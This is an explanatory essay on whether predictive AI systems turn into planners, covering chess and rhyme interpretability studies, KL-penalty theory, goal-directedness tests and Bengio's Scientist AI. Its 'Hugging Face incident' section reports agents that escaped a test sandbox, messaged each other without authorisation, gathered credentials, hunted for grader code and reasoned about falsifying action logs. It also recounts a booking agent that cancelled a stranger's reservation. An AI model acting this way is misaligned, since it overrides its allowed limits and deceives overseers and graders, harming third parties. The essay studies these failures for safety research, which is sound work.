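Chess is a good place to look for internal search, because playing well seems to require it and engineers know what a search would look like. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play if it learned only to predict. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict 15.3 billion of these estimates.

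In fast games on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

Strictly, this system is a predictor inside a planner that looks only one move ahead, because a program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. In a smaller comparison, a network that predicted Stockfish's chosen move directly, without such a program, solved 66% of puzzles, while a same-sized network that scored moves solved 83%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the larger amount of data available for scoring.

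The researchers did not look inside the network for a search, and good play doesn't prove that there is one. One weakness suggests that the system did not keep a plan from one move to the next. When several moves were almost certain to win, it sometimes switched between different ways of forcing checkmate without completing any of them, which could lead to a draw. The researchers dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the winning moves.

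*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the inside of the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, with the engine's usual search switched off. The version of the network studied had learned, through supervised learning, to match the results of an earlier model's searches.

The test used 22,500 chess puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not. The third move in each solution, counting both players' moves, is the player's second, made after the opponent replies. If the network works only from the current position, the square where that third move will land should have no special importance.

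To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly so that the best move changed. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the altered position. Doing this to the third move's landing square, about two-thirds of the way through the network, lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square in each puzzle had less than a third of that effect on the log odds.

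The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the one number that represents this connection's strength to zero would have cut a 50% probability for the correct move to 18% or less. A simple classifier could identify the third move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random settings.

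This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult positions. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play at a time, and planning requires comparing lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested for such comparison using 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Disrupting the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. He could not rule out that the network was using very sophisticated pattern matching.

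The look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the same network would have chosen at each stage of its calculation. The paper collects 8,648 puzzles in which the network had the right answer at an intermediate stage but then played a different move. Nearly half of the correct solutions ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were still present, but the last stages favoured safer moves over sacrifices. When the researchers counteracted that preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

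The training objective favored the correct moves over those mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates the network's training targets on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The cautious habit probably works well in ordinary games, and the network carries it over to rare positions where it is wrong. Because the same network uses both look-ahead and habit, a researcher who finds the machinery for planning still doesn't know when it will control the output.

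### Sokoban and rhymes

The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues examined is a clearer case of internal planning, since it formed routes for the boxes and replaced a route that would have failed. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study that also found planning in Sokoban. But the network Bush and colleagues examined learned from reward, so it isn't evidence of what prediction alone produces.

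Language models offer a case closer to everyday use. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, and found that it chose a word to end the second line and then wrote the line to reach that word. Before the model started the second line, its internal activity already represented possible last words, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green".

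| Network | What it learned to do | Who produced the data | Evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' chess network | Predict the chance of winning | Stockfish, by searching | Strong play, with no internal test |
| Leela's move network | Predict the results of a search | An earlier model, by searching | Look-ahead, and some signs of comparing lines |
| Sokoban network | Collect reward | The network, by playing | Forms, evaluates and replaces routes |
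| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Predict text, followed by further training | Mostly people | Picks a rhyme before writing the line |

Leela is the best evidence that training for prediction can produce look-ahead, because its move network learned only to match a target. But a planner produced that target, and doing some searching is a natural way to predict the results of a search. The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku is also inconclusive, because models of its kind usually go through reinforcement learning after learning to predict text.

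None of these experiments shows that a system trained only to predict can learn to plan from data that no planner produced. This is only slightly reassuring about language models, because people plan what they write and do, and human text reflects that planning. Looking ahead helps a network predict such text for much the same reason that it helps a network predict a chess engine's moves.

### Does good prediction require steering?

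*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally that a very capable system can't only predict. It divides intelligence into prediction and steering, which means bringing about some outcomes instead of others. Predictions can be judged objectively against what happens, and good predictors who start with the same information tend to agree. Steering has no such objective standard, so two equally skilled generals, for example, can fight for opposite sides.

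The supplement then argues that the work needed for excellent prediction involves steering. To predict a new physical effect, someone may have to develop a theory, design an experiment and build the apparatus. If they discover halfway through that the magnets are too weak, they have to change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next means choosing with a later result in mind. On this view, a system can't become superhuman at prediction without learning to pursue longer-term goals.

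The chess results support part of this argument. In Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, Leela's move network solved 88.6% of the puzzles on its own and 99.6% with 400 search simulations per move. Search made its answers more accurate, so a developer who wants accurate predictions has a reason to want search, whether it runs inside the network or around it.

But choosing what to compute is different from preferring one state of the world to another. Suppose the demand forecaster has one minute to prepare tomorrow's estimate. It might work out the effect of cold weather before that of a public holiday, because the weather usually matters more. It is choosing between calculations by how much each is likely to reduce the error. The city uses the same amount of electricity whichever the forecaster picks, and a search that covers only calculations would not include causing a blackout. Leela's look-ahead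 is similarly limited. It covers moves on a board, not ways to distract the opponent.

This reply works less well for experiments. A system that orders its own magnets acts on the world, and its choices affect what data it receives later. Because its records are no longer fixed, the main reason to expect that it won't favour actions for their effects is gone. Developers can avoid this by having people choose and run the experiments while the system predicts the results. They would probably learn more slowly, and competitors might not accept the delay. These are disadvantages of keeping the system a predictor, but they don't show that accurate prediction requires acting.

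The reply also assumes that a search over calculations will stay limited to calculations. Suppose a network contains a search whose goal is a small prediction error, and its world model includes the data centre it runs on. A plan to get more computers would then score well, and so would a plan to cause a blackout that made demand easier to forecast. Training on fixed records would never have rewarded such plans or penalised the goal behind them. As with the red doors, a network with the narrow goal and one with the wider goal could make identical predictions throughout training. More accurate scoring would not distinguish them, because it checks only their predictions.

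There is some reason to expect the narrow version, because a network that also looked for ways to change the world would use computation on options that never improved its training score. Some researchers argue that goal-seeking predictors would be rare for similar reasons. The supplement's argument makes it likely that strong predictors will search, but it doesn't establish that they will search for ways to change the world. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about optimizers whose goals and search procedures extend to the real world, and the experiments on chess, Sokoban and rhymes did not test for goals beyond the game or the poem.

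## Which kind are today's language models and AI agents?

Developers build today's language models in stages, and whether a model is closer to a predictor or a planner changes from one stage to the next. Cohen et al. described the leading models of 2024 as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. How much such a model behaves like a planner therefore depends partly on how far reward has moved it from that predictive model.

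### From text to tools

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which a company has a network learn to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, including web pages, books and program code. This lowers the log loss, and because the text is fixed, no prediction can change what comes next. Engineers call the result a base model. Given the start of a forum post about a crash, it continues as such posts usually do, perhaps with a working fix, a wrong one or a complaint. It is a predictor, even if it has learned to look a few words ahead.

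*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the usual procedure for the next stage, which uses human ratings. People compare pairs of texts, and the company trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which text a person would prefer. The company then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward covers a whole answer, so the horizon runs to the end of the answer. Training can favour an opening sentence because it leads to a better ending, but the reward does not depend on what the user does afterwards.

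The reward model is also a predictor, and an imperfect one. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, human raters agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. A language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

In a further stage, the company sets tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems that come with automatic tests. The model writes out its reasoning, runs commands, reads the results and submits a solution, and a grading program gives the reward. The horizon is now the whole attempt, which may include hundreds of commands. Training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely, including early steps that helped only much later, whether or not a person would have taken them. An attempt that fools the tests gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

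Finally, the company connects the model to software that lets it act. The model outputs a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The network's numbers usually stay fixed during this stage. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, distinguish the scaffold, which develops plans and proposes actions, from the harness, which controls the available information, tools and permissions. The goal comes from the user's instructions, and the software's limits determine how long the agent can work towards it.

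| Stage | What the stage favours | How far ahead results count |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Accurate prediction of fixed text | Not at all |
| Human ratings | Answers that the reward model scores highly | To the end of the answer |
| Checkable tasks | Attempts that pass the grading program | To the end of the attempt |
| Use with tools | The user's goal, if earlier training makes the model pursue it | Up to the end of the run, which can last days |

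A network trained to get good results may or may not compare options before it acts, because a model-free policy can act well without doing so. A language model can also compare options in its written reasoning. If it lists three possible repairs, predicts what each would break and picks the safest, it is planning, provided that the written comparison determines what it does.

### The penalty that holds a model near its starting point

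Training a language model on reward alone tends to ruin it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy under reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Researchers have seen models become less fluent and more repetitive after such training, in tasks from translation to writing code. A perfect reward would not solve this, because people would not want a model that could write only one story, even if that story were the best.

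Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the base model, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs x that π produces, so it grows when π often produces outputs that π₀ rarely would.

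The shop's predictor can serve as a small base model. It assigned probabilities of 69.9% to ordering from supplier A, 30.0% to ordering from supplier B, and 0.1% to option C, which is typing a false figure into the ledger. A system that always orders from B has a divergence from the predictor of ln(1/0.300), or about 1.2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For a system that always chooses C, the divergence is ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats.

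Korbak and colleagues show that the objective is highest when the model's probabilities are

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for output x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule for a predictor conditioned on success. The base model supplies the prior probability, and the exponential of the reward takes the place of the chance of success. The proof rewrites the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps.

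For the shop, let the reward be the average fraction of a full load that the ledger shows, which is 0.8 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 32.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 45.9% | 53.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 1.0% | 66.2% | 32.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 98.7% |

As the penalty weakens, the system goes from behaving almost like a predictor of the manager to behaving almost like the planner that altered the ledger.

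Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for this kind of training. Training on reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, while a method that matches a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results. They therefore attribute the success to matching a target distribution. In their view, a tuned chatbot approximates a predictor that has been given evidence about what people like.

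That reading explains why the chatbot remains fluent and varied, but it offers little reassurance about planning. In the last row of the table, the model that results from a valid Bayesian update chooses the false ledger entry 98.7% of the time. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary and say it doesn't yet explain some regularities in how reward grows during training. Hubinger and colleagues add that, in practice, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

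### Why the penalty may fail with a very good predictor

The base model only estimates how people behave. Suppose the shop's manager would never alter the ledger. The predictor can't learn that from 1,000 mornings, so it leaves C a probability of 0.1%. A system that always chooses C then has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the predictor but an infinite divergence from the manager. Limiting a system's divergence from the predictor therefore doesn't limit its divergence from the manager.

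Cohen et al., who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proved that this gap remains when the predictor is ideal. Their predictor considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. It has watched trusted people act for a long time. Then something happens that has never happened before, an event E. From that moment, some policy π can achieve an expected score above any chosen level v below the maximum, while its divergence from the predictor ξ stays small:

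KL(π‖ξ) < c × [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)]

K is the length of the shortest program that computes the item in brackets. U is the goal, and vξ is the level v multiplied by the probability the predictor gave to everything that has happened so far. The constant d covers the code for a search and a few other instructions, and c only converts units.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the trusted people with a twin that predicts the same behaviour until E happens, and then predicts whatever actions score best on U. The twin's program is slightly longer, so it starts with less weight. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight. Observations from before E can't reduce that ratio, because the two have made identical predictions. Once E happens, a planner can follow the twins' predictions from then on for a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

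More training data barely helps. As records accumulate, simple, unprecedented events become rarer, so K(E) rises. But Cohen et al. also proved that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

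The result implies danger only if a near-maximal score is dangerous. To support that premise, Cohen et al. rely on the earlier argument that a capable enough planner would seize control of its reward. "Add up the rewards" is a very short program, so K(U) would be small for such a planner.

The researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The base version of Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent, also built on Mixtral, wrote the teacher's. After each of the student's replies, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The researchers had found that when an agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed an ordinary penalty for diverging from the base model. They therefore gave the agent a fixed divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token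 conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing. Its silence tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early to establish this pattern, after which each further silence used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies and rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it established the pattern only some of the time.

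An agent that always does something the base model would do once in about 22,000 conversations uses ten nats of its budget. Cohen et al. doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. GPT-3.5, which they used as a judge, rated the base model's teacher above the agent in 85% of comparisons at the smaller budget and 89% at the larger one.

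Empty replies were about as frequent in long conversations as in short ones with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, even though the same budget allowed less divergence per token in longer conversations. Cohen et al. therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over an episode rather than the average per token.

The experiment supports part of the theory. Reward pushed a predictor towards a simple, unhumanlike pattern with little divergence from the base model. But Mixtral is far from an ideal predictor, and the teacher became silent without taking control of anything. Cohen et al. say that both the model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within the divergence limit, but training might not find it. They propose a more cautious base model that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet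 has a practical way to train one.

### How hard do models pursue the goals they are given?

The stages of training show what developers reward, while tests can show what the finished model does with a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models use all the ability they have. They defined goal-directedness as

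(actual score − random score) / (best score possible with the model's own abilities − random score)

A goal-directedness of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17.5 cm, and its towers average 17 cm. The model gains 2 cm over chance out of a possible 2.5 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.8. A model with weak abilities can therefore score 1 if it uses them fully.

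All the tasks used three to five imaginary blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one, the model could measure each block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%, before building a two-block tower. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, it had to build those towers while the program randomly changed 20% of the model's actions and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction. The last task combined all of these. Everitt and colleagues also tested each skill separately, then simulated how well a model with those skills could have done.

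They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failing was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

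Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property. It also differs from raw ability, since GPT-4o could build towers almost perfectly when that was its only task but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

In the tasks with two towers, all the models needed a hint in the instructions before they reliably recognised that their first arrangement might not be the best. Without the hint, they often didn't start comparing options, which is a part of planning. The study left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. It also measured only the models' pursuit of the goal in their instructions, which may conflict with goals from training, such as keeping answers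 short.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon", which is easy to mistake for a planning horizon but measures something different. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a time horizon of eight hours completes about half of the tasks that would take such a person eight hours.

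Some day-long tasks need a plan for the whole day, but others need only a sensible next step, such as running the tests or correcting the line that caused an error, repeated several hundred times. Two models with the same time horizon can therefore differ greatly in how far ahead they consider results. Time horizon is also based on how long tasks take a person, and the model may finish them in minutes. A longer time horizon is good evidence of greater ability, but it doesn't show that a model has changed from a prediction system into a planning system.

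### The sceptics' case

Everitt and colleagues cite several 2024 studies that found language models lacked critical planning abilities. They also cite a 2023 study of dialogue in which the models did not work towards any goal of their own over several turns and failed to ask clarifying questions. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

A more recent sceptic, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that today's agents can book a restaurant table or summarise a document but fail in the unpredictable physical world. Safety-critical machines need failure rates of around one in 100 million hours, which he considers impossible with current AI components. He also argues that prediction alone can never amount to planning, because a world model can estimate what might happen, but something else has to weigh competing goals and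 decide what to do.

This last point agrees with Cohen's division, since a planner needs a goal and a way to compare options as well as a world model. The stages of training suggest that a language model might get the goal from reward, which favours some results over others, and might compare options in its written reasoning. Sifakis's point about reliability is separate, because a system that plans badly is still a planner. It may be harmless if its plans fail early, but it may also do a lot of damage before they fail.

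### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, without any human directing them to, got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

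OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

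Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier strategies as they put in more effort. By contrast, the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 often stopped measuring too soon.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's scorer worked. Early accounts, according to Fortune (2026), had described them as looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Within hours, the agents had discovered a shortcut that gave them the secret codes. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made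 no such check, so the codes would have passed without the extra effort.

The conduct fits the definition of a planner. One agent considered several ways around the supposed check and divided the work among hundreds of others. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group later. Acquiring such resources is a textbook instrumental goal. Some of these projects continued for days. The conduct also gives the sceptics some support, because the agents based their plans on a false belief about the scorer and sometimes obstructed each other's work.

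The agents' behavior partly resembles that of the planner in Cohen's argument about reward. They ran experiments to find out what determined their score, and then looked for ways to control it. Cohen's planner, however, secures its reward indefinitely and against everyone, while these agents were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever the agents reasoned about falsifying the record of their actions, they aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

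The evidence about the agents' aims comes largely from their written reasoning, which may not show everything that determined their actions. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the list of questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report.

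Hacking tests are unusual, but Lu and Bengio describe similar behaviour in an ordinary setting. An Australian man asked a personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and it cancelled that of the person at the front of the queue, which moved the man up to third. He told the agent to undo the change, but it could not restore the booking, so a one-step plan had harmed someone he never mentioned.

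The software around a model also affects how it behaves, which an assessor who looked only at the network would miss. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

### Reward or imitation?

OpenAI's explanation centres on training with reward. The company names four patterns: cheating to obtain reward, persisting on tasks that appear impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to search for hidden files or grading code had become more frequent as the run went on. Training reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a software package found a way to copy the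 original, submitted the copy and received a high reward.

Unauthorised messages between agents also became more frequent during that run. OpenAI believes this began as a side effect of other training that had taught agents to work together on shared tasks.

Lu and Bengio suggest another source of some misaligned conduct. A model that learns to continue human writing also learns to imitate the drives of the people who wrote it, such as loyalty to one's own group. They think this could explain behaviour that makes little sense as a way to achieve the user's goal, such as peer preservation, in which an AI system breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. However, they class the Hugging Face attack mainly as reward hacking.

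Parts of the incident look more like imitation than the pursuit of a score. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Other agents found the message board and refused to take part. A system that pursued only its own score would have no reason to risk failing its task for others or to object on ethical grounds.

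Reward training can explain some of this too. If OpenAI rewarded agents for working well together, a habit of helping could carry over to strangers with different tasks. Training for good conduct could have produced the refusals.

The rise in cheating during training is the best evidence that reward is a cause, but it doesn't show where the first attempts came from. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a system already tries, just as the shop's policy could learn about C only by occasionally choosing it. A model that has only been pretrained imitates human text, which describes many people cheating on tests and asking friends for the answers. The model could therefore have first cheated by imitation, and reward could then have made cheating common.

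A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same tasks, with the rewarded shortcuts removed for one copy, and then put both in the same situation. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the conduct arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover that. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

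The remedy depends on what causes the conduct. If reward is the main cause, better grading should help. OpenAI is adding graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. If much of the conduct comes from imitation, it could persist despite better grading, and developers would also have to change what models learn from text. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists planned alignment work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

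## Can a capable predictor be kept from becoming a planner?

Reward and imitation may both have contributed to the behavior of today's agents, so one remedy is to train a system that neither collects reward nor imitates people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. It would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, but have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it. In July 2026, LawZero announced a formal argument that training is very unlikely to make such a predictor dangerous.

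### Three parts of agency

The proposal rests on a definition of agency with three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions a system can take. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal, such as a chess program's preference for winning over losing. A program that fits recorded diagnoses has no such preference, but it would acquire one if engineers gave one disease double weight. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge.

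Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of that risk. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, restricts both goals and affordances in case one restriction fails, and its intelligence can then grow. Its training is meant to give it no goals, and it can only output probabilities, which limits its affordances.

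The restriction on goals matters more than the restriction on outputs, because a system that can only announce numbers could still choose a number that starts a bank run.

### Marking claims as claims

A predictor meant to cover every subject has to learn mostly from text, and people write to persuade and deceive as well as to inform. A model that learns to continue their text learns how to persuade and deceive, along with the facts.

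*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the data before training. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a named source said something at a certain time. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a true record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) points out that if such claims flooded the internet, an ordinary language model would start to repeat them, while a predictor trained on the rewritten data would only learn more about the people who make them.

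Whenever a record shows someone making a claim, training adds the claim itself as an unobserved statement, and the predictor must also estimate the probability that it is true.

In the shop, the ledger now counts as a record of what somebody typed. Suppose supplier A delivers on 80% of mornings, and the ledger then always shows a full load. On 5% of the mornings without a delivery, somebody still types in a full load. If the ledger shows a full load, the chance that the boxes are on the shelf is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05), or 98.8%. Suppose also that customers write to say the shelf is empty on 1% of mornings with stock and 60% of mornings without. If a customer writes this, the chance falls to 57%. A planner scored on this estimate would gain nothing by altering the ledger if the predictor knew about the alteration.

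The method works only if the predictor's answer to "is it true?" describes the world rather than what people would say. Outside mathematics and science, few training records are marked as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the difference between facts and claims anyway, because one fact can explain many people's claims more briefly than a separate explanation for each. They present this as an assumption to test.

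When a listener asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, answered that the unobserved statements might drift away from their ordinary meaning. He had arguments that they would not, but could not rule it out. Researchers could look for drift by checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions of the same claim.

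### One right answer to every question

The training target is the Bayesian posterior. It starts with a probability for every possible theory of the world, gives more weight to theories that fit the data, and averages their predictions. For a statement y in a context x,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the set of n records, and P₀ is the prior, which assigns probabilities to theories before any data and favours shorter ones. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the records of a new drug equally well. One predicts no injuries, and the other predicts that the drug will injure 20% of patients. The posterior weights the two theories equally, so it gives a patient a 10% chance of injury. Ordinary training might produce a model that has learned only one of the theories and outputs 0% or 20%.

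Engineers would train the predictor on an objective that is zero only when its answer to every question matches the posterior. The data and the prior determine a single right answer to each question, so a perfectly trained predictor could not choose answers for their effects. Computing the posterior exactly is impractical, so a real predictor would only approximate it, though more computation would improve the approximation.

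The posterior can also be wrong if there are too few records or the prior is poor. Bengio and colleagues use "honesty" to mean only that an answer depends on the evidence and not on the answer's effects. They pay special attention to false confidence. At a tolerance of 0.1, the predictor fails if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. But the proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, which is harder to establish.

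### No credit for consequences

A predictor might pick up a goal before its predictions get close to the posterior. The second part of the design therefore requires that training never favour a predictor because of what its answers cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes, and choosing between saved versions by how accurate their forecasts were after release. Engineers may use records of what happened after a release in a later training run, but only as ordinary data.

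Accuracy alone would not be enough to keep a predictor from becoming a planner, as Bengio and colleagues show with an example. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the chance of a rise. If the forecast gives any chance between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in this range is accurate. A predictor could therefore push the number towards 5 while staying accurate, by announcing a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number is below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

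Their formal condition, consequence invariance, removes this freedom. If swapping some future events for others changes neither the past nor the prior probabilities, it must not change the predictor's answers either. In the example, up and down are mirror images, so the announced chance of a rise at 2 must equal the announced chance of a fall at −2. The steering predictor announces 75% for the first and 25% for the second, so it violates the condition.

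A predictor that pushed the number towards 0 would meet the symmetry condition, because that pattern is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's questions can express, which they did not analyse. They apply the condition to the training process, not to every predictor along the way, because a half-trained network will break the symmetry through ordinary mistakes. Outsiders would find it hard to tell from the system's behaviour whether the training met the condition.

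The rule against selecting for consequences has to apply to the company's choices as well as to the training program. If a company trained five designs and kept the one whose forecasts attracted the most customers, it would be selecting for the forecasts' consequences, even if those consequences played no part in any training run. To follow the rule, the company would have to give up this normal way of improving a product.

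### Does this make the forecasts less accurate?

When people respond to a forecast, a system that ignored their response would often be wrong, as Armstrong's counterfactual oracle was about company profits. Scientist AI doesn't ignore it. Training gives no credit for effects, but the predictor still has to predict them. Engineers can ask it what would happen if the system announced q, for many values of q. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for an announcement that stays correct once people have heard it:

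q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

The "do" treats the announcement as an action, so it gives the predictor no new evidence about the past. For the bank whose interest rates follow its default forecasts, the only solution is 20%, so the bank would get the accurate forecast rather than the 10% forecast that scores better.

In the bank run example, both 10% and 99% are solutions, and the scaffold has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues require it to follow a rule that people have written down and audited, such as preferring the announcement that leads to less harm. Following such a rule still steers the outcome, as Heitzig's objection to these rules implies, but people can read the rule and change it.

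For some questions, no forecast is accurate once it is announced. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, which cuts the real chance to 10%, and crowd onto it when the forecast is lower, which raises the real chance to 90%. The scaffold then announces the forecast that comes closest to being right, which is about 50% and is wrong by about 40 percentage points.

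Getting the what-if answers right is also difficult, and Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem. Historical records seldom show what would have followed from a forecast that nobody made. Engineers could set up small artificial cases in which forecasts change outcomes and add the results to the data. A system that learned directly from its own announcements would get more of this evidence, so preventing this probably reduces accuracy somewhat where forecasts matter most.

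### The theorem

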